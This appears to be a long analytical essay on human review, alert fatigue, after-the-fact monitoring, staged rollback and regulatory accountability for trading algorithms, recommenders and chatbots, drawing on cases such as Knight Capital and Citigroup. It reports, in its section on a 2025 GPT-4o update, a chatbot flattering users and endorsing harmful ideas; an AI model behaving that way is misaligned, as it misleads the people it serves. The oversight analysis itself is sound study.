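Duolingo tested the proctors of its online English exam for errors of commission. The proctors review recordings of test takers along with alerts from software that looks for cheating. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes the experiment, which Duolingo published in October 2025. The researchers attached fabricated alerts for copying out a text to sessions in which nobody had cheated, and mixed these sessions into the proctors' ordinary work. The proctors upheld half of the fabricated alerts, even though they scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks.

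The researchers then revised the written guidelines, without changing the software, to tell proctors that an alert was only preliminary, that the decision was theirs, and that they needed independent evidence from the video before upholding it. Proctors then rejected 71% of the fabricated alerts, up from 50%. The two rounds ran one after the other, without random assignment, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

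The new guidelines also led proctors to reject more genuine alerts, 13% instead of 9%. If half of 1,000 alerts are genuine, the change prevents 105 false accusations and lets 20 more cheats through. If 95% are genuine, it prevents about 10 false accusations and lets 38 more cheats through. An operator therefore needs to know what share of its alerts are genuine to tell whether more sceptical reviewers would help.

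Lee also cites a Wharton study in which people could consult an AI assistant while solving reasoning problems. Correct answers from the assistant raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong answers lowered it by about 15. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

The size and persistence of automation bias appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People rely less on a machine's answer when they are asked to decide before seeing it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check, but can otherwise make people rely on it more.

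A chatbot's operator could hide the monitor's score until the reviewer has given a verdict. A trading supervisor could note the position she expects before opening the risk screen, much as the Citigroup trader had a figure in mind. Both methods take extra time, so they suit escalated cases and periodic checks better than a live stream of alerts.

### Warnings that doctors override

When most alerts are false or unimportant, people can also make the opposite mistake and stop taking them seriously. This is called alert fatigue. Medicine has some of the best data on it because prescribing software records how doctors respond to each warning.

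Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts in the 23 studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Expert reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate. Because this range is so wide, an override rate alone is probably weak evidence of whether doctors are careless or the alerts are poor.

A very high override rate may not mean that doctors ignored the alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions. The most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). If they did what they said, about 60% of the overrides followed the advice. *Overall performance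 of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* also notes that a doctor may override an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart test because of the alert.

Some overrides put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode alerts most often. About a third were inappropriate, and more than a quarter of the inappropriate ones exposed the patient to dangerously low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it. Because the study covered only the most frequent overriders, other providers may have done better.

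Traders can become used to warnings in the same way. In November 2020, a trader on the same Citigroup desk closed a common pop-up about price limits, according to the PRA. This time the pop-up was a sign of a real fault, a software update that had applied limits to orders that shouldn't have had them. The loss was minor, but the firm had learned 18 months before the $444 billion order that its traders might click past a familiar pop-up.

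### What an override rate hides

Suppose a monitor sends reviewers 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern real errors. The reviewers override 900 alerts, and 870 of those overrides (nearly 97%) are correct. The other 30 let real errors through, so the reviewers catch only 20 of the 50.

Other teams could dismiss the same number of alerts with very different results:

| Team | Alerts dismissed | Dismissals that were right | Real errors caught |
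| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches every error | 900 | 100% | 50 of 50 |
| The team in the example | 900 | 96.7% | 20 of 50 |
| Misses every error | 900 | 94.4% | 0 of 50 |

All three teams have an override rate of 90%, so the rate doesn't distinguish them. The share of overrides that are correct is hardly more useful. When most alerts are false, almost any dismissal is likely to be right, so this share is less than six percentage points lower for a useless team than for a perfect one.

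The operator needs to know the catch rate, the share of real errors that reviewers stop. It can estimate this by having independent experts reread some of the dismissed alerts, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the experts reread 100 of the 900 and find three missed errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 80%. Rereading all 900 would take only 30 hours at two minutes each, which most operators could do occasionally.

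The operator should also count the good decisions that reviewers stop. A reviewer who upholds every alert would catch all 50 errors but also block 950 harmless replies or orders. These figures also exclude errors that the monitor never flagged.

### When someone notices and the decision goes wrong

Noticing a problem isn't enough if the reviewer can't stop the system, or if whoever decides gives the warning too little weight. For example, before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some expert testers told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI later explained that it had to decide whether to hold back the update based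 only on the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

Users soon noticed the flattery, and some complained that the model endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then withdrew the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. According to journalist Carl Franzen, it also said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises the lesson as testing for such problems like any other safety risk.

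Programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but it doesn't mean any tester should be able to veto a release, because testers might also have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine. The company could find out how often this happens by recording every such concern and what happened afterwards. Until then, it could let a concern delay a release for a week while somebody designs a test for it, since a release can usually wait that long without much harm.

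The same choice arises with feeds. If late-night viewing by teenagers has risen past the limit set for it and a team releases a new ranking anyway, the team is overriding a guardrail and should have to explain why.

In the other case, OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of a person later suspected of a mass shooting in Canada, but it hadn't notified the authorities. The Hungarian news site 24.hu reports that the company later apologised and promised to strengthen its safety protocols. In July 2026, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence. The alerts give parents a chance to act, but they don't help if the user is an adult or the family never linked the accounts.

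A report might not have prevented the shooting, and the right threshold for reporting is hard to choose. Suppose reviewers confirm violent threats from 1,000 accounts a year, and two of the users go on to attack someone (invented figures). If the company reports all 1,000, police will investigate 998 people who wouldn't have attacked anyone. If it reports only the 30 who name a target and a date, it may miss one of the two attackers. Even with better detection, the company has to set this threshold before a case arrives, and settle who decides, how quickly, and who reviews a decision not to report.

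### Rules for overriding

Citigroup had many controls but weak rules on who could override them. The PRA's and FCA's findings show what each part of override governance is for. The rules in the table are examples, not the regulators' requirements.

| Question | Example rule | What happened at Citigroup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which limits can nobody on the desk override? | A hard block on the total value of a basket | London had none, though New York had had one since 2013 |
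| Who can override the others? | The trader for small breaches, a risk manager for large ones | The trader could dismiss every soft warning alone |
| Does anyone else have to agree? | A second person approves any basket above $100 million | The soft block at $100 million needed no second person |
| Must the person give a reason? | A specific reason for the most serious breach | One button overrode all the soft warnings |
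| When does an exception end? | After 30 days unless someone renews it | A limit that staff loosened in March 2020 was still in force in May 2022 |
| Who checks the overrides? | An independent team reviews a sample every month | A 2020 audit found that managers in a related business didn't monitor them |

The limit suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised it from 5% to 15% in 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, which may well have been sensible. Nobody reviewed the limit until after the 2022 error. The FCA says that with the limit at 5%, the system would have suspended more orders and sold fewer shares.

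People can also get round a limit by changing it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum-value limit in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the approval the bank's policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the traders didn't know they needed approval. Still, a firm that audits only overrides could miss changes to limits, which last longer.

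A second approver helps only if they judge the case independently. In the earlier example, the reviewers let 30 of 50 errors through. An independent second reviewer with the same skill would let about 18 of those 30 through, but one who approves whatever a colleague has approved would let through all 30. Sending all 900 dismissals to a second person would also double much of the work and encourage reviewers to defer to their colleagues in this way. Reserving second approval for the cases that could do the most harm makes more sense.

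Stated reasons can also become a formality if everyone picks the first item on a menu. To make them more useful, an override record should ask separately whether the alert was right and whether the action should go ahead, two questions that Lee's team found its proctors were answering together. If software detects headphones and the reviewer sees a hearing aid, the detection is reasonable but a penalty would be wrong. From a single "no", the developers would conclude that the detector had failed. Similarly, a doctor who overrides a drug warning and then monitors the patient accepts that the alert was correct.

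The rules should be stricter for letting a system continue than for stopping it. A trader who wants to send a huge order can wait for a second opinion, but a supervisor who sees losses mounting should be able to halt the algorithm alone and explain her decision afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers need to know they may override the system, to train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and to face no career penalty for slowing things down. For example, a moderator whose bonus depends on how many cases she closes has a reason to agree with the system.

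### A trial that could settle the question

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct testing. For trading algorithms, recommenders and chatbots, the most convincing test would be a randomised trial with planted errors:

1. Experts agree on a set of errors, from obvious ones to subtle ones that no fixed limit would stop. A trading firm plants them in a realistic simulation, and a feed or chatbot operator plants them in its review queue.
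2. The operator randomly assigns reviewers to their current way of working or to an improved one, with fewer alerts, the most serious at the top, and a rule that they need independent evidence. It also runs the same cases through the automatic controls alone.
3. For each group, it measures how many planted errors somebody stops before the harm reaches a set size, how many good decisions reviewers wrongly stop, and how long they take.

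The operator needs the comparison with automatic controls alone to tell whether the reviewers add anything. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

A trial needs about 95 planted errors in each group of reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, if the results are independent. They won't be quite independent, because some reviewers are better than others. If each reviewer sees 10 planted errors and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 180 planted errors, spread over 18 reviewers.

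The planted errors must also be rare, or reviewers will pay closer attention than usual. If one alert in 200 is a planted error, each group has to review 36,000 alerts to see 180 errors. At two minutes per alert, that takes 1,200 hours, or about 67 hours for each of 18 reviewers. A large chatbot or video service could easily run this test and repeat it months later to see whether attention fades. Trading is harder to test because, with one planted fault every 20 hours, 180 faults would require 3,600 hours of simulated trading in each group, or about five weeks of full-time work for each of 18 traders. Several firms could share the cost.

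If reviewers stopped a substantial share of the serious errors that automatic controls let through, before most of the harm occurred, the trial would support having a person who can intervene. If they stopped few of these errors even under the improved design, the operator would have to tighten its automatic limits or slow the system down, and shouldn't count live reviewers as a safeguard against them.

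## Whether monitoring after the fact can limit the harm

Asynchronous monitoring, which checks decisions from logs, can only prevent later harm, so it helps only if somebody finds a fault and stops it before it has done most of its damage. How much damage it does by then depends on how long three steps take:

harm = extra harm per unit of time × (detection delay + decision time + time to stop)

Detection delay is the time between when a fault starts and when somebody notices it. Decision time is the time spent working out whether the alarm is real and agreeing what to do. Time to stop runs from that decision until the fault has no further effect. The formula assumes harm builds up at a steady rate, which is roughly true of a chatbot with constant traffic but less so of a trading algorithm in a falling market.

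Suppose an update to the chatbot in the earlier example raises the share of harmful conversations from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that is 9,000 extra harmful ones. Reviewers read a random 1,000 conversations a day and raise the alarm at the third harmful one. They now find about one a day, so the alarm comes after three days on average, after about 27,000 extra harmful conversations. One time in twenty, the third find takes more than six days. If managers then need half a day to confirm the problem and engineers need six hours to restore the old version, nearly 7,000 more extra harmful conversations take place in the meantime.

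If the operator releases the update to only 1% of traffic and draws the whole audit from that 1%, the alarm still takes about three days, but the update causes only 90 extra harmful conversations a day, or about 270 in total. To keep the harm that low after a full release, the operator would need 100,000 reviews a day, which would occupy all 555 reviewers. However, nobody audits the other 99% of traffic during the partial release, so reviewers could miss a new problem with the old version.

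### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Even if the update adds no harm, reviewers will find a harmful conversation about every ten days, so they will have found three after about a month. An operator that keeps a running count therefore needs a way to discount old cases.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this with a running score. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and hospitals use a version of it to monitor surgical results. After each review, the operator updates the score:

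new score = max(0, old score + weight)

The weights, as given in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, depend on p₀, the normal rate of failure, and p₁, the lowest rate that the operator considers unacceptable:

- harmful case: weight = ln(p₁/p₀)
- harmless case: weight = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

With p₀ at 1 in 10,000 and p₁ at 1 in 1,000, a harmful conversation adds 2.3 to the score and a harmless one subtracts 0.0009. Reviewing 1,000 harmless conversations a day therefore lowers the score by 0.9 a day, so it returns to zero about two and a half days after a single harmful conversation is found. If the alarm threshold is 3, finding two harmful conversations within about 1.8 days of each other will trigger the alarm.

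A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. For the audit of 1,000 conversations a day, the approximate averages are:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay after the update | Extra harmful conversations by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 weeks | 2.2 days | 20,000 |
| 5 | 16 months | 3.5 days | 32,000 |
| 7 | 10 years | 5 days | 45,000 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 7 makes false alarms about 50 times rarer but only slightly more than doubles the delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that, in general, the time between false alarms under this method grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. That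 result assumes known rates before and after the change. It also assumes that cases are independent, which would be false if failures were clustered.

An operator that waits for a monthly total will usually be slower to notice a problem. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling surgical results over time can delay noticing that they have got worse.

Small changes are the hardest to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to monitor companies that run language models for others, notes that the detection delay grows with the inverse square of the change. If an update does half as much extra harm per day, the alarm takes about four times as long, so the total harm before the alarm roughly doubles. Suppose the update only doubles the rate of harmful conversations, adding 1,000 a day. A chart tuned to that change, with the same 16 months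 between false alarms, would take about seven weeks to detect it. By then the update would have caused about 50,000 extra harmful conversations, more than the severe fault would have caused before its alarm.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million in a morning. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

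The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written code to take part. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Power Peg split a large order into small ones, and a counter stopped it once the large order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again.

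From 27 July, Knight's staff copied the new code onto its servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", and it sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

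When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened and knew something was wrong. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. The account where the positions appeared had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit could have stopped the orders within about a second.

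Technology staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the orders. A faster alert, such as the one RTS 6 requires within five seconds, would have changed little after the market opened. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. At an average loss of about $10 million a minute, disconnecting after five minutes would have kept the loss to roughly $50 million, although the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions.

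The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC (2013) announced that the settlement was its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's order suggests that either a second technician checking the servers or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the episode.

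### Staged release and automatic rollback

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else, and widens the release if nothing looks wrong. Engineers call the small group a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests but receives 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail.

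Google warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing results before and after, because something else may have changed at the same time. Running both versions together solves most of this problem and makes an inaccurate monitor much more useful. Nearly all the flags from the monitor in the earlier example are false, but if an update makes harm ten times as common, the share of conversations flagged rises from 1.01% to about 1.10%. After about 200,000 conversations with the new version, that difference would be clearly larger than chance would explain.

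A staged release to 1% of traffic takes two days to reach 200,000 conversations, while a full release takes half an hour. Either way, those conversations include about 180 additional harmful ones. If managers and engineers then need five hours after the alarm to decide and restore the old version, a full release adds nearly 1,900 more harmful conversations, and a staged release adds 19. When a monitor reads everything, a staged release therefore prevents harm mostly after the alarm. It also keeps a comparison group, without which the operator might mistake the rise in harmful conversations for ordinary variation in traffic.

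The operator can cut decision time to almost nothing by having the alarm automatically roll the system back to the previous version. A false alarm then does little harm, since the operator only goes without the new version for a few days while somebody investigates. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists milder responses to an alarm, including an audit, human review or the suspension of a single feature. These are better when the old version has its own problems, or when something other than the update caused the alarm.

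Knight's case shows how staged rollout and rollback can both fail. Knight installed its new code in stages, but the programme that used the code didn't start until the last day, so staff presumably couldn't see in the earlier stages how the code would handle real orders. When they removed the new code, this didn't restore a working version. A rollback needs a complete earlier version, including its settings, that engineers have tested recently.

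An operator can also limit how much harm its releases cause over a month. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes an "error budget". A service that aims to be available 99.99% of the time can be unavailable for the other 0.01%. Once the service has used up that allowance, the team releases only urgent fixes until the service has recovered or a new month begins. A chatbot's operator could set a similar limit on confirmed harmful conversations, though it would have to justify the limit it chose.

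### What the operator can undo

A trading firm can cancel open orders at once, but it usually has to sell the shares it has already bought at whatever price the market offers. Other traders can also lose money. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades, but after the 2010 crash they canceled only those at least 60% away from the earlier price, which would not have helped a buyer who overpaid by 10%.

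A recommender's operator can restore last week's ranking within minutes, which makes a feed the easiest of the three systems to reverse. But some effects remain after the ranking is restored. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people kept following the accounts that X's algorithm had led them to. A recommender also learns from what people watch, so the operator may need to remove data collected while the fault was active. Otherwise the restored ranking could keep showing dieting videos to a teenager because she watched them during the faulty week.

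A chatbot's operator can correct a reply, but it can't undo what a user has already done because of it. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, for example, but couldn't reverse the decisions people had already made on its advice. The operator may have only minutes to act if the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, but a user may take weeks to act on bad pension advice, so a correction the next day could prevent the whole loss.

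The same statistical method can shorten the delay within a single reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens a model produces between starting to make something up and the alarm. A basic CUSUM took 41 tokens. Scoring each token better cut this to 18, or roughly a dozen words, even without combining the scores over time. The theoretical minimum was 1.3. A delay of 18 tokens could let a chatbot stop or correct itself before the user acts, unless the false statement is a single wrong number.

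### Notice and repair

After a rollback, the operator still has to find the people the fault affected. The chatbot has about 30,000 harmful conversations in three days with the faulty update, including 3,000 that would have happened anyway. The operator can run its monitor over all 30 million conversations from those days, but the monitor will flag nearly 330,000, and only 9% of the flags will be correct. Writing to every flagged user would needlessly alarm about 300,000 people, while checking the flags first would take 11,000 hours.

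If the update reached only 1% of traffic, the monitor would flag about 3,300 conversations, and six reviewers could read them all in about three days. They could then tell roughly 300 people which advice was wrong. Staged release also makes it practical to warn people individually, which is a good reason to use it even when the operator expects to detect faults quickly.

In a useful notice, the operator tells the user what was wrong, when it happened and what to do now. The operator needs to protect the user's privacy, because a message about an eating disorder, for example, could reach a shared phone. When the fault is urgent, such as a dangerous dose, the operator should probably notify users before reviewers have finished, even though this means more false warnings.

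Harm is easiest to repair when a company can give everyone the same remedy. In spring 2026, faults in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, lowered the quality of its work. Anthropic then reset all subscribers' usage limits, so it didn't need to work out who had lost time. A uniform remedy like this couldn't compensate people for harmful medical advice.

### Slow, private and irreversible harm

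A staged release reveals only harm that appears while the stage lasts. Some harm builds up more slowly, so the operator should also track exposure, such as the number of dieting videos teenagers see, which could rise on the first day. A rise in exposure doesn't prove harm, but waiting for proof could mean exposing every user for a year.

Harm in private conversations produces few complaints. Reviewers can still find it by reading a random sample of conversations, though a small sample may miss a substantial increase. If they review 1,000 conversations a day for a week and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 4 in 10,000. But if an update had tripled the rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000, they would still have about a 12% chance of finding no harmful conversations that week.

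Irreversible harm can happen before anyone can plausibly respond. If a chatbot encourages a suicide attempt within one conversation, an alarm three days later can protect only other users. The same is true of a payment that a criminal withdraws within minutes. These cases need a check before the reply or action takes effect, or a limit on what the system can do.

Some faults also appear only at full scale. Google notes that performance problems typically appear only under heavy traffic, so a test at a quiet time may miss them. An algorithm that trades small amounts safely might move the price when it trades large ones, and users of a new feed may affect each other more once everyone has it.

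### How often detection comes in time

The public record consists mostly of individual failures. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's replies. Users began reporting problems in early August, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), but the company did not announce that it had dealt with all the causes until 12 September, in *Model output quality* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

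The three faults in Claude Code the following spring lasted between four and 34 days. Anthropic lowered the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A bug in how the system stored earlier work lasted 15 days, from 26 March to 10 April, and an instruction to write shorter replies lasted four days. Anthropic said that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

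Anthropic's internal tests also missed the faults. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions from the public, that the storage bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic promised broader tests and more gradual releases. These faults all affected the quality of the chatbot's work, which users notice and complain about. A fault that made the chatbot more flattering might have drawn fewer complaints and lasted longer.

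The broadest study of such incidents, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), examined incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including customers and engineers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other services. Automatic monitors also raised more false alarms for generative AI, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Generative AI incidents took 1.7 times as long to mitigate on average, and engineers used a rollback in 15.2% of the serious cases studied in depth.

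These figures suggest that monitoring of generative AI was immature, but they don't show how often monitoring limited the harm. The study doesn't report actual times, because company policy kept them confidential. It also mostly concerns slow or failed services, and invalid output, which includes poor replies and faulty content filters, made up only 14.5% of the serious cases. Many of the services were still in development or preview, and their monitoring may well have improved since 2024.

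To settle the question, operators would need to record the same facts about every incident:

- when the fault began, when the first warning sign appeared, and when somebody understood it
- when somebody decided to act, and when the fault stopped having any effect
- how much harm had occurred at each of those times, and how much of it the operator later repaired
- whether a monitor, a reviewer, a user or an outsider found the fault, and how much traffic it had reached

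The records must include faults that a staged release caught early. Companies rarely publish these, and leaving them out makes detection look worse than it is. Faults that nobody found are also missing from the records, which makes detection look better than it is. Operators could estimate how many faults they miss by planting harmless test faults.

An operator also needs to commit in advance to a definition of stopping a fault "in time". It could set a maximum acceptable harm for each kind of fault, then count the incidents it stopped before the harm reached that level. With 100 comparable incidents, it could estimate the share stopped in time to within about 10 percentage points. A large chatbot or video service might collect that many within a few years, but trading firms would probably have to pool their records through a regulator.

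## Who must answer for decisions nobody reviewed

Limits, monitors and staged releases all let some harm through. The person harmed then wants to know who is responsible, but no employee may have seen the decision. One view is that the company should answer for every output, as if an employee had produced it. The other is that it should answer for its process, meaning how it chose, tested, limited and monitored the system. The choice affects what counts as validation. A supervisor who holds a company responsible for its process will accept evidence about that process, but a customer who lost money on a wrong answer cares only about that answer.

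### How banks validate a model

American banking has a well-developed version of process accountability. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. The deposit insurer, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under this guidance, validation has three parts, all of which independent experts should be able to challenge. Each part suits a model that predicts loan defaults better than it suits a chatbot.

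| Part | For a model that predicts loan defaults | For a chatbot built on a large language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual soundness | Is there a good reason why income and missed payments should predict default? | Nobody can trace in full how the model turns a question into an answer |
| Outcomes analysis | Did borrowers default as often as the model predicted? | Most answers have no later event to compare them with |
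| Ongoing monitoring | Does the model still work now that customers or the economy have changed? | The vendor may have changed the model itself |
| Independent challenge | Can experts outside the team find faults and get them fixed? | The experts may lack the vendor's code and data |

Suppose the loan model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 450 do. The bank then knows that the model underestimates defaults, and by how much, without asking anyone's opinion. But somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's answer about a mortgage was right, so outcomes analysis of chatbots has all the problems of sampled audits and fallible reviewers.

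Conceptual soundness is under the most strain. The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025 and published a summary in February 2026. Several participants said validation couldn't continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread, because tracing how inputs lead to outputs was no longer workable for complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. Firms would benefit from dropping a test they find hard to pass, which is a reason to discount their opinion somewhat, but the technical point is sound.

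Monitoring depends on the bank knowing which model it is using. According to the Bank of England's minutes, members of its AI Consortium pointed out in February 2026 that vendors can change a model at short notice and that firms have little control over this. A bank could validate a chatbot in March and, without changing anything itself, be running it on a different model in April.

The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough influence to get it changed. Participants in the roundtables described a shortage of AI skills. A bank could use a second language model to challenge the first, but the two may well make the same errors.

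### The replacement for SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the three US agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and the independent challenge but gives banks more flexibility in how they carry them out. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, a bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. In urgent cases, it can use a model before validation is complete if it considers controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

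That flexibility might have helped with language models, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to determine the controls for them through their own risk management. The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The guidance therefore covers a trading algorithm that forecasts prices statistically, but not a simple price collar on its orders or the bank's generative chatbot.

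The guidance also provides little accountability. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to work out how to handle agentic AI for themselves.

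In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The FDIC has since issued its own request, but about its examinations of banks' information technology. In it, the FDIC mentions agentic AI and asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from well-controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

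The OCC went further on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. Following an October executive order, the OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence". OCC (2026) bases the level of control more on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

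The OCC's AI supervisory framework covers human approval for consequential decisions, records good enough to reconstruct what an AI system did, and procedures for suspending the system or reversing harmful actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Greenberg Traurig expects examiners to look harder at payment agents and real-time credit decisions (*OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026). People have especially little time to approve these actions, so the records and the ability to reverse an action will probably matter more there.

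None of this creates new duties. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC prepared the document with AI help and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it. Such review is harder to promise for a million conversations than for one report.

### Away from individual outputs, then partly back

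Other regulators have moved towards judging the process. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told a conference on 30 June that financial rules weren't written with autonomous agents in mind, and that keeping a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said more sophisticated arrangements for accountability might be needed. She left open who should be liable when an agent makes a wrong or fraudulent payment, and how customers should dispute one.

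In the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warn that human checks on individual outputs are an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before using AI in it.

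The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June, with 12 voluntary practices, one of them on human oversight. In it, the FSB accepted that people can't continuously monitor each decision an agent makes and recommended adding AI that monitors other AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The industry mostly wanted flexible guidance. In July the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body, argued for guidance based on principles and warned against turning the FSB's examples into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026).

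The FSB's final version of 15 October was stricter about human oversight than the draft. The FSB calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped the draft's instruction to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that AI agents don't reason like humans. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the report as saying that agents can also change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

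Dropping the comparison with employees makes sense. A manager can infer a lot about how a trained employee will handle the next case from her last fifty, but much less about how an agent will handle it if its tools changed yesterday. Still, approval triggers, like any escalation, work only for actions that can wait.

Britain's FCA holds that firms remain responsible for what happens to consumers, whatever tools they use. On 19 October it published examples of good and bad practice, summarised in the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who was in charge of it, so staff had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged. The FCA expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas. This makes a named person responsible for the process, and she can't excuse herself by saying she never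 saw a particular output.

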